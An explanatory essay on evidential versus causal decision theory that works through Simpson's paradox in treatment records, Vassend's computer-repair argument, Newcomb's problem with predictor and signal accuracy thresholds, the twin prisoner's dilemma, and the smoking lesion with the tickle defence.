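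But like the farmer with her two facts, this doctor needs some view about what produced the totals. Suppose she thinks that either the earlier doctors gave the drug to sicker patients, as in the full table, or the drug really does raise the death rate from 20% to 33%. If she finds these equally likely, and her choice is no evidence about which is true, the expected death rates are 27.75% with the drug and 27.5% without. She should prescribe if she is more than about 51% confident that selection explains the totals, and CDT gives the same advice at the same threshold. A working doctor would usually have good reason to suspect selection.

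The essayist who wrote about the sprinkler went further in a similar dispute. A commenter described a vaccine that lowers the risk of infection in both a high-risk minority and the low-risk majority. Mostly the minority take it, so vaccinated people are infected more often overall. The essayist replied that if the conditional probabilities were all he knew, he would refuse the vaccine for a child whose group he didn't know. He would even commit himself to refusing it after learning the group. He reasoned that the probabilities don't rule out that choosing the vaccine affects which group the child is in.

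That is a lot to accept, and the commenter's case doesn't require it. The commenter stipulated that vaccination doesn't change a person's group. A parent who knows this, and whose choice isn't a sign of her child's group, should have the same credence about the group whether or not she vaccinates. She should therefore vaccinate. Someone who didn't know whether the vaccine moved children into the high-risk group would have reason to hesitate.

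### The same figures, opposite advice

The doctors' record is an instance of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association between two things reverses when the data are split into groups by a third. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, also count cases where the association disappears or emerges. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) takes its introductory example from a familiar real-world comparison of two kidney stone treatments. One had the higher recovery rate overall, but the other had the higher rate for both small and large stones.

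Statistics for smaller groups are sometimes the wrong guide. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) gives a table of 850 patients who received one of two treatments, here called the old and the new. In one group, 50% did well on the new treatment and 25% on the old. In the other, 90% did well on the new and 80% on the old. Across all the patients, the old treatment did slightly better, by 56% to 54%. Of the 400 patients on the new treatment, 360 were in the first group, where patients tended to do badly.

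If the groups are small and large stones, the treatment can't have affected which group a patient is in. A doctor who doesn't know the size of her patient's stone should therefore weight the two groups by their shares of all 850 patients, whichever treatment she is considering. The new treatment then has a 64% chance of a good result and the old one 44%.

Suppose the same numbers describe patients whose blood pressure was high or low *after* treatment. The new treatment may push many patients into the worse group, and if it does, it may well do the same to the doctor's next patient. If the patients on the two treatments were alike beforehand, the totals are the right guide, and she should choose the old treatment by 56% to 54%. *Causal Theories* (2013) explains that separating patients by their later blood pressure would be a mistake here because it removes part of the treatment's effect.

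EDT can give both answers with one formula. In each case, the doctor averages a treatment's results across the two groups, weighting each group by her credence that the patient will be in it *given that she chooses that treatment*. That credence is the same for both treatments in the kidney stone case but differs between them in the blood pressure case.

*Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) divides the cases in the same way. If the treatment directly influences the result and nothing else correlates them, one should go by the totals. If a common cause lies behind the correlation and every variable has just two values, one should go by the finer groups. Dong and colleagues add that some instances of the paradox don't come from a common cause at all, so a reversal in the data isn't enough to tell which kind of case one is in.

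HIV treatment can combine the two structures. Suppose doctors assign a first course of drugs by lottery, check each patient's health, and give a second course mainly to those who are doing badly. The result of the health check is then an effect of the first course and a cause of the second. For a plan that fixes both courses in advance, the doctor needs

P(death | both courses) = the sum, over all results h, of P(death | first course, h, second course) × P(h | first course)

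Here she weights each result of the check by how often it follows the first course, whether or not a second course was given. A second course in the record is a sign of a bad result, but the one in her own plan isn't, because she settled on it before the check. Counting deaths among the patients who had both courses would repeat the error of using the totals. The formula also assumes that the earlier doctors decided on the second course using no information about the patients' health beyond the check.

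### Does EDT need causal knowledge?

In these examples, the doctor needs causal knowledge to choose which mix of patients to use. She has to know whether the groups are stone sizes or later blood pressures. Pearl writes on his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, that he often cites Simpson's paradox as proof that human brains run on a causal calculus rather than a statistical one.

EDT's defenders can accept all this, because the formula still uses an ordinary conditional probability. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* supports them on the technical point. It analyzes its table twice, once with Pearl's rules for interventions and once with ordinary Bayesian inference from a model that includes the causal assumptions, and gets the same answers.

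The forum post *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist* goes further, claiming that statistical relationships are all there is to causality as far as decisions are concerned. It argues that EDT and CDT agree if the agent's beliefs contain the independences that her causal diagram implies and she conditions on choosing A *after receiving the inputs she received*, instead of on A alone. The doctor's choice is connected to the severity only if she can see it, and then the severity is one of the inputs she conditions on.

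One commenter objected that different causal diagrams can imply the same independences. For instance, a record of fevers and infections fits equally well with infections causing fevers and with fevers causing infections. The post's author replied that the diagram should include the agent's decision. Deciding to take aspirin would lower her credence in an infection if fevers caused infections, but not if infections caused fevers. The two diagrams therefore differ statistically once they include her decision.

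The reply works, but it leaves open how she should form those credences. As with the sprinkler, she needs either an experiment or some knowledge of what led the people in the record to act as they did, and such knowledge is effectively causal.

The post's own examples suggest that EDT still differs from CDT in that case, though several commenters conclude that the two are then the same. Two identical agents can expect to choose alike even though neither affects the other, and knowing the causal diagram doesn't remove that correlation, which EDT takes into account and CDT ignores.

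### When the best act is to do nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT also fails in everyday cases with no such correlation. He compares it with *interventionist decision theory*, a version of CDT that builds on causal diagrams. He traces it to Glymour and Meek's 1994 paper and names Pearl, Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern among those who developed it. The theory scores an act by

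CEU(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S | do(A)) × U(A and S)

For the doctor who prescribes the drug, this leaves the proportion of severe cases at 50% and gives the 22.5% without a further premise that her choice is no evidence about the severity. Vassend also reports Hitchcock's point that do(A) isn't an event in the agent's original probability space, so the agent can't simply condition on it. Dawid's regime indicator avoids this problem by enlarging the space.

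Vassend's example is a computer that works most of the time but occasionally freezes. Its owner has no technical skill and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, and she can work this out without precise probabilities from two claims:

1. Leaving the computer alone will not change the probability that it works.
2. Trying to fix it will lower that probability.

He makes the case more exact with a small machine that works if and only if two of its parts are in the same state. The second part nearly always follows the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first part is equally likely to be in either state and the second matches it 95% of the time, so the machine works 95% of the time. Going to the cinema leaves the chance of a match at 95%, but forcing the second part into a fixed state breaks the link and lowers that chance to 50%.

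EDT uses conditional probabilities, so Vassend translates "will not change the probability" as P(works | leave alone) = P(works), and "will lower it" as P(works | interfere) < P(works). He argues that they can't both be true. P(works) must be an average of the probabilities given each available act. If one of those equals the average and the rest are below it, the average would be lower than itself. Conditioning on a common cause won't help, because there isn't one in this example.

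Many philosophers deny that agents have credences about their own acts, and Vassend tries to avoid assuming that they do. He requires only that an agent's other credences be consistent with some assignment of probabilities to her acts. For instance, it would be irrational for her to be 90% confident of passing a test but only 20% confident given that she studies and 20% confident given that she doesn't, because no probability of studying would make those credences consistent.

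Vassend's proof has a gap here. An agent can meet his requirement by assigning probability 1 to leaving alone. P(works) then equals P(works | leave alone), because the acts of interfering have no weight in the average, and both claims can be true. Vassend needs the stronger assumption that the agent assigns interfering a nonzero probability. That assumption is natural for someone who is still deciding, so the argument can be repaired, but it also suggests what is wrong with his first claim as a statement about EDT.

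Suppose the computer has run without freezing in two weeks out of three while its owner left it alone. This record gives her P(works | leave alone). Vassend thinks she should also be about 2/3 confident that the computer will work next week, whatever she believes about her own plans. But if there is a 10% chance that she will take a screwdriver to it, and this would cut the chance of a good week to 1/3, her overall confidence should be 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 63%. A flatmate who knew her habits would be equally confident. Learning that she had gone to the cinema would raise this to 67%, because it would rule out the screwdriver. EDT still correctly advises her to leave the computer alone, since it is 67% likely to work if she does and 33% likely if she uses the screwdriver.

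Vassend considers this response and objects that it entangles the owner's beliefs about her computer with her beliefs about what she will do. An interventionist can use one set of probabilities for the undisturbed computer and another for the computer while its owner works on it, but Vassend sees no reason for an evidential theorist to keep both. However, his equations define the undisturbed probabilities by conditioning on her leaving the computer alone, so one set of credences already contains them. The owner can compare P(works | leave alone) with P(works | interfere) and ignore the overall figure. She doesn't need precise numbers, only the belief that the computer will do worse if she opens it.

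The paper's first version dates from 2013, and Vassend says that most of its journal reviewers disliked it. It seems to have drawn no published reply by late 2026. The most interesting part is his answer to several reviewers who defended EDT on the grounds that it takes an agent's credences as given, however she arrives at them. Vassend replies that if any route to a credence is allowed, the dispute between EDT and CDT disappears. An agent could set her credence in cancer given that she smokes equal to the probability of cancer given do(smoking), and EDT would then give the same advice as CDT in the gene case without any argument about desires or inputs. He adds that a complete theory should identify the rational act and explain why it is rational, and that real people often reason from claims like his two without calculating anything.

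He is right that evidential theorists can't accept every way of forming a credence, but they can prevent the trick without banning causal reasoning, by requiring credences to fit the agent's total evidence. A doctor who knows how earlier doctors chose their patients has evidence that her own choice is unconnected with the severity of the illness, so she may use the interventionist's 22.5%. A smoker in the town of EDT agents, who believes that people with the gene lapse five times as often, has evidence that her own lapse is connected with the gene. Her credence that she has the gene should be 56%, even if do(smoking) leaves it at 20%.

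## How does the answer to Newcomb's problem change with what the agent knows?

In the medical cases, EDT and CDT usually agreed once the agent knew how the people in the record had made their choices. In Newcomb's problem, they disagree even when the agent knows exactly what causes what. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

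An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is opaque. She can take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*). Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would one-box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would two-box. Nothing she does now can change what is inside. She knows all this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

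One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers point out that the contents are already fixed, so the agent gets whatever is in the opaque box on either choice, and taking both boxes gets her another $1,000. Nozick found that people split almost evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". The encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing.

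### How good must the predictor be?

Let r be the agent's credence that the forecast is right, and suppose it is the same whichever choice she makes. Then:

V(one box) = r × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000 = (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected value when the predictor's accuracy, r, is greater than 0.5005, so EDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is right only 51 times in 100. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* uses an accuracy of 90%, which gives one-boxing an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

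The condition can also be written without r. Since the million is worth a thousand times the sure $1,000, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever

P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes) > 0.001

This difference does not affect CDT's advice. If the agent's credence that the box is full is p, CDT assigns one-boxing an expected value of p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 more, so it recommends two-boxing for any value of p and any predictor.

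### Seeing the money, or the scan

If the agent can see into the opaque box before choosing, EDT changes its advice. If the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it is empty, they are worth $0 and $1,000. Her choice may still be good evidence about the contents for someone who hasn't looked, but it can't tell her anything more, so both probabilities in the condition above are 1 or both are 0. (If the forecast concerned what she would do on seeing a full box, this would be a different problem.)

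The agent can lose her reason for one-boxing without seeing the money. Wells describes a predictor who forecasts one-boxing if and only if a brain scan reports a certain neural property, E. The scan is a good guide because one-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all people have E, 95% of those who have it one-box, and 95% of those who lack it two-box. The scan is correct about E 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to what people choose.

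| What the agent knows about herself | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about E | $905,000 | $96,000 |
| She has E | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| She lacks E | $50,000 | $51,000 |

An agent who knows that she has E is still unsure what is in the box, because the scan may have misread her. But her choice doesn't affect how likely a misreading is, so E screens off the choice from the contents, and EDT recommends two-boxing. (If she read the scan's printout instead, she would know the contents outright.)

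Wells makes the same point with a problem he calls Bluecomb, where an observer fills the opaque box for people who look blue-eyed. Even if blue-eyed people tended to one-box, an agent who knew her own eye colour would learn nothing about the box from her choice, although a stranger who heard her choice might. So under EDT she should take both boxes.

Knowing that the predictor uses a brain scan isn't enough, because if she doesn't know her own result, her choice is still evidence of what the scan found. Strong confidence about her result may not be enough either. If she is 99% confident that she has E, the expected value of one-boxing is still about $950,000, compared with about $806,000 for two-boxing, because choosing both boxes would reduce her confidence that she has E to 84%. E must also be the only thing that connects her choice with the forecast. If the predictor also used her diary,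 her choice would still be evidence about the forecast even if she knew E. Some defenders of EDT argue that introspection always gives an agent the knowledge she needs in Newcomb's problem, so EDT recommends two-boxing after all.

### A signal that is nearly always right

Some agents have imperfect evidence about what is in the box, so they fall between an agent who knows nothing about it and one who can see inside. The following calculation, which isn't from the literature, uses only Bayes' rule to find how good the evidence must be before EDT switches to two-boxing.

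Before choosing, the agent sees a light that shows "full" or "empty". Suppose the light is right 99% of the time whatever the box contains, and given the contents, its errors are unrelated to her choice. The predictor is 90% reliable, including about people who see the light. Suppose the light shows "empty". Out of 10,000 people who one-box, 9,000 have a full box, and 90 of them see "empty". The other 1,000 have an empty box, and 990 of them see "empty". So 90 of the 1,080 one-boxers who see "empty" have a full box, or 8.3%. Out of 10,000 people who two-box, 8,920 see "empty", and 10 of those have a full box, or 0.11%. EDT recommends one-boxing because its expected payoff is $83,333, against $2,121 for two-boxing.

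Here are the results for other levels of accuracy when the light says "empty":

| Accuracy of the light | P(full), one box | P(full), both boxes | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.2% | $500,000 | $13,195 |
| 99% | 8.3% | 0.11% | $83,333 | $2,121 |
| 99.9% | 0.89% | 0.011% | $8,929 | $1,111 |
| 99.99% | 0.090% | 0.0011% | $899 | $1,011 |

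EDT switches from one-boxing to two-boxing when the light is about 99.989% accurate, or wrong about once in 8,900 readings. The threshold is the same if the light shows "full". At 99% accuracy, one-boxing after "full" is worth $998,879 and two-boxing is worth $917,667.

The threshold is so high partly because of the stakes. A million dollars is a thousand times the sure $1,000, so one-boxing is justified even if the probability that the box is full is only 0.001 higher if she one-boxes than if she two-boxes. Her choice is also strong evidence about what the box contains. If she one-boxes, the odds that the box is full are 9 to 1 before she takes the light into account. The light has to bring those odds down to about 1 to 1,000, so it must be nearly 9,000 times as likely to signal "empty" when the box is empty as when it is full.

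The threshold for the light's accuracy falls to 99.88% with a 60% reliable predictor and rises to about 99.999% with a 99% reliable one. With the original predictor, a 98.8% accurate light would be enough if the opaque box could hold only $10,000.

The 99.9% row shows how far apart the two theories are. An agent who sees "empty" is more than 99% confident that the opaque box is empty whichever choice she considers, yet EDT recommends giving up $1,000 for a 0.89% chance of a million. That would be an excellent trade if giving up the $1,000 gave her that chance, but causal theorists will say that her choice doesn't affect what is in the box, so she gives up the $1,000 for nothing.

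### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

Newcomb's problem has a more familiar relative. Two suspects in separate cells must each confess or stay silent, and each cares only about her own sentence:

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 5 years | 0 years |
| Stay silent | 8 years | 1 year |

Staying silent is called cooperating and confessing is called defecting. Confessing gives a shorter sentence whatever the partner does. But suppose that the partner is a psychological twin, who tends to reason in the same way and reach the same decision. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts the agent's credence in a match at 80%. Counting each year in prison as −1:

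V(stay silent) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4

V(confess) = 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4

EDT recommends silence at this level of similarity and at any level above two-thirds. CDT recommends confessing, because the agent's choice doesn't affect her twin's. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis describes the situation as two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The twin's silence corresponds to the million, and the shorter sentence from confessing corresponds to the extra thousand.

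An agent who follows EDT stays silent when she doesn't know her twin's choice but confesses when she does, whatever it was. If the twin confessed, confessing gets her 5 years instead of 8, and if the twin stayed silent, it gets her 0 instead of 1.

Fairly weak evidence about her twin's choice can be enough to make her stop cooperating. Suppose a guard tells her what her twin did, and his errors are independent of her own choice. If he reports that her twin confessed, she should confess once he is more than about 82% reliable. If he reports that her twin stayed silent, she should confess once he is more than about 93% reliable. These thresholds are much lower than the one for Newcomb's problem because the stakes are closer in size. Her twin's choice changes her sentence by 5 to 7 years, and her own changes it by 1 to 3.

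Voting can have the same structure. In the textbook chapter's example, a voter is almost sure that a single vote won't decide the election, but she thinks that 1–2% of her candidate's supporters will decide whether to vote for the same reasons as she does. Under CDT she should stay at home. Under EDT she should probably vote, because her voting would be evidence that all the others in that group will too. If she already knew how many of them had voted, she should stay at home under EDT as well.

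### Best in either case, but not best overall

An evidential agent therefore prefers to take both boxes if she knows that the opaque box is full or knows that it is empty, but only one if she doesn't know which. This looks like a mistake because it conflicts with *dominance*, the principle that an act is better overall if it is better in every case.

For EDT, dominance holds only when each act leaves the cases equally probable. The condition fails in Newcomb's problem:

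V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000

Each amount in the second line is larger than its counterpart in the first, but the full box has most of the weight in the first line, and the empty box has most of it in the second. Unequal weights like these also made the drug look harmful in the totals of the doctors' record.

Causal theorists also restrict dominance, because otherwise it would support the student's wasted-effort argument. Their restriction, however, depends on whether the act can *affect* which case obtains. Studying can affect whether the student passes, but the agent's choice can't affect what is in the box, so their version of dominance applies to Newcomb's problem.

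One objection to EDT's advice to take only one box appeals to what the agent knows about better-informed people. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out an argument of this kind and traces it to Nozick. If the agent knew what the boxes contained, she would take both whatever the contents were, so it seems she should defer to her better-informed self and take both now. The textbook chapter instead uses a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will always signal "both", so the agent can follow the advice without waiting for it.

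The agent in Newcomb's problem knows which act a better-informed person would recommend, and EDT tells her to do something else. Evidential theorists therefore can't simply reply that people often have to act without knowing what is best. A rescuer who doesn't know which of two mine shafts the miners are in may reasonably block neither, although blocking the right one would be better. But she doesn't know which shaft a better-informed person would tell her to block. For the same reason that EDT rejects the better-informed recommendation in Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows it would pay to avoid finding out what is in the box, as a later section explains.

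The best evidentialist reply is that the friend gives the same advice whether the box is full or empty, so the agent learns nothing about the money from it. If she follows the advice, there is still a 90% chance that her friend was looking at an empty box. She accepts that two-boxing pays $1,000 more given the actual contents, but denies that this settles the choice while her act is still evidence about those contents. Her position is consistent but unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks such evidence shouldn't count.

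### When dominance misleads

Kment agrees with the causal theorists about some versions of Newcomb's problem but thinks their dominance principle is too strong. He uses an example of Ahmed's in which the agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guaranteed that she would keep it down.

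| | Keeping it down was guaranteed | It was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

Her choice doesn't affect the past or the laws, and raising her arm pays more in either column. But if she raises it, keeping it down wasn't guaranteed and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, that was guaranteed and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment conclude that she should keep it down, as EDT recommends. This is a serious problem for unrestricted causal dominance, because she is certain she can't collect the $10. But Kment reports that the causal theorist James Joyce defends raising the arm in a variant of the case, arguing that an agent whose act is already determined doesn't face a real choice.

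In Kment's own theory, an agent evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything her decision doesn't affect. The answer to Newcomb's problem therefore also depends on her view of determinism. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and she is 50% confident that the opaque box is full. If she is certain that facts beyond her influence fix her choice, Kment's values match EDT's, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If she is certain that they don't, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, so she should take both boxes.

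This change is abrupt, because the second pair of values applies even if she thinks those facts make one of her choices 99.99% likely, as long as they don't guarantee it. Kment replies that the agent's credences, given that each act is possible, also change abruptly at that point, so the values should too. In practice, few agents would be affected. When she is unsure whether her choice is predetermined, he averages the two pairs of values. If she also thinks her two choices are equally likely, a credence of about 0.2% that her choice is predetermined is enough for his theory to recommend one-boxing. Most people who are unsure about determinism would therefore take one box.

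### Foreknowledge of a coin toss

Yesterday's forecast was about something already settled when the agent chose. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, considers evidence about the outcome of a future chance event, such as a crystal ball might provide.

In his first case, God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin. Betting on heads pays $100 if she is right, and betting on tails pays $50. Going by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Then Satan, whom she has reason to trust, tells her that the coin is fair but that when she bets, it lands tails about 99% of the time. A bet on heads is now worth about $1 and a bet on tails about $49.50. Lewis held that someone with evidence like this should base her credences on it and not on the chances, so she should bet on tails.

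Price then adds the option of not betting. Satan's information now concerns only what happens *if she bets*, and Lewis's version of CDT uses credences that aren't conditional on her act. Price takes those credences to be 50% for each side, so CDT recommends heads. Each answer Lewis could give now has a problem. If he recommends heads whether or not she can decline, he ignores evidence that he said should count. If he recommends tails in both cases, he abandons CDT. If he recommends tails only when she can't decline, then adding an option that nobody would take reverses his advice.

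This argument is weaker if the agent has credences about what she will do. If she is 90% confident that she will bet, her credence in tails is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%, and CDT recommends tails as well. It does so whenever she is more than about 34% confident that she will bet. Price would object that a deliberating agent has no such credences, so his argument works best against causal theorists who agree with him on this point.

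His second case looks just like Newcomb's problem. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of those who one-box and heads for 99% of those who two-box. EDT assigns an expected value of $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing. On the usual understanding of causes, taking a box can't influence a fair coin, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

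Price thinks that the agent should one-box both here and in Newcomb's original problem, provided that the correlation is strong enough to survive any way of choosing. He proposes that an outcome depends causally on an act if an ideal judge of the evidence, in the agent's position, would change the outcome's probability when supposing that the agent performs the act. CDT is then EDT plus the principle that the agent's beliefs about causes should guide her credences in outcomes given her acts. The two theories always agree, and the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem counts as affecting what is in the box. Price says that someone who prefers the ordinary notion of cause can keep it, but should then accept that CDT gives the wrong answer in these unusual cases.

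Causal theorists will object that Price has only changed the meaning of "cause". He replies by asking why causation in their sense should guide choice, and he compares them to someone who keeps betting on heads because the coin is fair, however often it lands tails. The comparison is less convincing for Newcomb's problem than for the first bet. Price admits that someone who bet on tails and won would have won nothing by betting on heads. But by ordinary standards, someone who took one box and got the million would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both.

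On Price's view, whether to one-box depends on the predictor. He suggests asking whether the correlation between choice and prediction would remain if people were assigned to one-box or two-box at random. It would if the predictor could foresee the random draw. A predictor who relied on a brain scan from the night before could not, so Price would recommend two-boxing in that case, even to an agent who didn't know the result of her scan. EDT as defined here tells that agent to one-box unless something else she knows screens off her choice from the scan.

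## Does knowing one's own desires and intentions change the verdict?

An agent who knows the result of her own brain scan may learn nothing more from taking one box. Few people have such a scan, but most have some idea of what they want. In the early 1980s, a few philosophers argued that this ordinary self-knowledge is enough to protect EDT from its best-known counterexamples, medical cases in which a hidden condition makes people want something harmless and also makes them ill.

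### The smoking lesion

The standard case is the earlier one about harmless smoking, though philosophers usually make the hidden condition a lesion instead of a gene. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all people have the lesion. It raises the chance of wanting to smoke from 0.1 to 0.9, and it raises the chance of cancer from 0.1 to 0.9 independently of the desire. People who want to smoke do so with probability 0.8, and people who don't want to smoke do so with probability 0.1, whether or not they have the lesion. Out of 1,000 people:

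| Desire to smoke | Smokes | People | Get cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 328 | 82% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| No | Yes | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| No | No | 450 | 81 | 18% |
| Unknown | Yes | 450 | 337 | 75% |
| Unknown | No | 550 | 163 | 30% |

Suppose smoking is worth 10 to an agent and cancer costs her 100. If she goes by the last two rows, then

V(smoke) = 10 − 74.9 = −64.9

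V(abstain) = −29.6

and EDT tells her to abstain. CDT leaves her credence in the lesion at 50% whichever act she considers. Her chance of cancer is then also 50%, so smoking scores −40 and abstaining −50. Most people who hear the story agree with CDT. Lewis accused theories like EDT of "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news", as *Egan and Agents*, a paper on repairing EDT, quotes him.

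Some people find the smoking example hard to think about because smoking does cause cancer, but other versions avoid this distraction. In one, a parasite that causes toxoplasmosis makes people fond of cats, and the question is whether to stroke a cat that is known to be free of it. *Egan and Agents* uses an example of Price's about Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors have discovered that a state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate. The chocolate doesn't cause the migraine, which follows whether they eat it or not. Coco would enjoy the chocolate, but eating it seems to be evidence that he will get a migraine.

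### The tickle defence

The first two rows of the table give the defenders' answer. An agent who knows that she wants to smoke has an 82% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes:

V(smoke) = 10 − 82 = −72

V(abstain) = −82

EDT now recommends smoking. Her desire to smoke is evidence that she has the lesion, but she already knows she has the desire, and acting on it gives her no further evidence. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*, after an imagined sensation from which the agent can tell which condition she is in.

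The original calculation is also a little odd. It assigned smoking a value of 10, so the agent must have had some idea of how much she liked it, but it used a cancer rate for people whose likings were unknown. Fallenstein argued similarly on a research forum that an AI system would know from its own utility function whether it valued the counterpart of smoking, and would choose correctly if it took that into account. This reasoning works only if the lesion affects the liking that the agent knows about. Someone who knew she wanted to smoke only because she thought it looked elegant might learn little from that about whether she had a lesion that causes cravings.

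### When introspection is incomplete

People can be unsure what they want, or how strongly they want it. The next table shows what happens when the agent is only partly confident that she has the desire, assuming her choice would otherwise follow the pattern above.

| Confidence that she has the desire | P(cancer), smoke | P(cancer), abstain | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.9% | 29.6% | −64.9 | −29.6 |
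| 90% | 81.1% | 60.7% | −71.1 | −60.7 |
| 99% | 81.9% | 79.2% | −71.9 | −79.2 |
| 100% | 82% | 82% | −72 | −82 |

If she is 90% confident, abstaining would still be a welcome sign that she had misread herself, so under EDT she should abstain. The advice changes when she is about 96% confident. If cancer were 100 times as bad as smoking is good, instead of 10 times, she would have to be about 99.6% confident for the advice to change.

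Lewis objected to the defence. In a passage quoted in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023), he conceded that the conflict can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, who may be unable to tell, before they act, how strong their beliefs and desires are.

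Huttegger replies that one could say the same of any theory of ideal choice. CDT requires the agent to work out what causes what and how confident to be about it, which can also be too hard for real people. He thinks the fair comparison is between the best version of each theory. He adds, following Stalnaker, that introspective access doesn't have to be conscious or articulate, since if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs.

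This reply is reasonable if the question is which theory suits an ideal agent, but it doesn't help the smoker who is 90% confident. She must be surer before the tickle defence applies to her, whereas CDT recommends smoking without requiring her to study her own mind any further. An evidential theorist can either accept that she should abstain, as he accepts one-boxing, or look for a different repair.

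*Egan and Agents* proposes a rule for EDT that doesn't require Coco to introspect. Coco is either in the pre-migraine state or not, and his choice about the chocolate won't change that. If he is in it, refraining would give him misleading evidence, and if he isn't, eating would. So whenever he compares the two acts by the evidence each would give him, he relies on one misleading piece of evidence. The paper recommends that, in such cases, he use the same fictitious credence in the pre-migraine state for both acts. EDT then tells him to eat the chocolate. But he can apply the rule only if he knows that the state is causally independent of his choice, and the equal credences are stipulated, so this is closer to adopting CDT for certain problems than to defending EDT.

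### From cravings to beliefs and desires

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum essay in favour of evidential reasoning, objects that the tickle defence changes the problem. In the original, a gene or lesion makes people *choose* something. In the defence's version, it makes them *feel an urge* to choose it, and the essayist sees no reason why that version should matter.

Eells had an answer to this. He assumed that a common cause makes a rational person act in a certain way only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which the act is best, and that she believes this about herself. The lesion might give her a craving, persuade her that smoking is sophisticated or make her care less about old age. In each case, the influence on her choice passes through what she believes and wants. If R is a full description of the beliefs and desires that bear on the choice, then

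P(cancer | smoke and R) = P(cancer | abstain and R)

Eells called such a description a *metatickle*. A metatickle need not be a bodily sensation, so the argument covers every case with a common cause, including Newcomb's problem if something in the agent's mind caused both her choice and the forecast. Eells concluded that EDT, properly applied, gives the same advice as CDT.

His original argument also assumed that a common cause and its two effects form a *conjunctive fork*, meaning that the effects are independent of each other whether the cause is present or absent. Some causes may not form one. Suppose a different lesion always produces either both the desire and the cancer or neither, with equal probability. Among people who have this lesion, the desire raises the chance of cancer from 50% to 100%, so the lesion doesn't screen off the desire from the cancer. In *Common Causes and Decision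 Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defended EDT without assuming a fork, and concluded that the theory's presuppositions concern rational deliberation, not the nature of causality. The defence still requires that only the agent's desire influences what she does. If that condition holds, a person who knows that she has the desire learns nothing more by smoking, even with the all-or-nothing lesion.

### When the cause bypasses desire

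Suppose the lesion also weakens people's resolve. Among people who want to smoke, 80% of those with the lesion do, but only 50% of those without it. An agent who knows that she wants to smoke is 90% confident that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is about 85% if she smokes and about 73% if she abstains. This 12-point gap outweighs the 10 points that smoking is worth to her, so she should abstain according to EDT, even though she knows exactly what she wants.

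Eells could say that a rational agent's resolve doesn't weaken in this way. But even rational people make slips, and Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, bases an objection on them. Armendt identifies three premises in the argument of Eells and of Eells and Sober: (1) a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation; (2) she knows these well enough; and (3) if her acts sometimes fail to match her choices, she takes the failures to be symmetric, meaning roughly that they favour neither result.

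Armendt tests the third premise with Bas van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. The twins always decide alike, but either may slip and do the opposite of what he decided, and their slips tend to coincide. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each slips once in 100 times, and that when one slips the other does too in 90% of cases. One twin examines her beliefs and desires and finds that they lead both of them to decide to confess. She could now stay silent only by a slip, and in that case her twin has probably slipped as well. With the prison terms used earlier:

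V(stay silent) = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−8) = −1.7

V(confess) = 0.999 × (−5) + 0.001 × 0 ≈ −5.0

EDT recommends silence, and no amount of self-knowledge changes this, because the slips don't come from anything she believes or wants.

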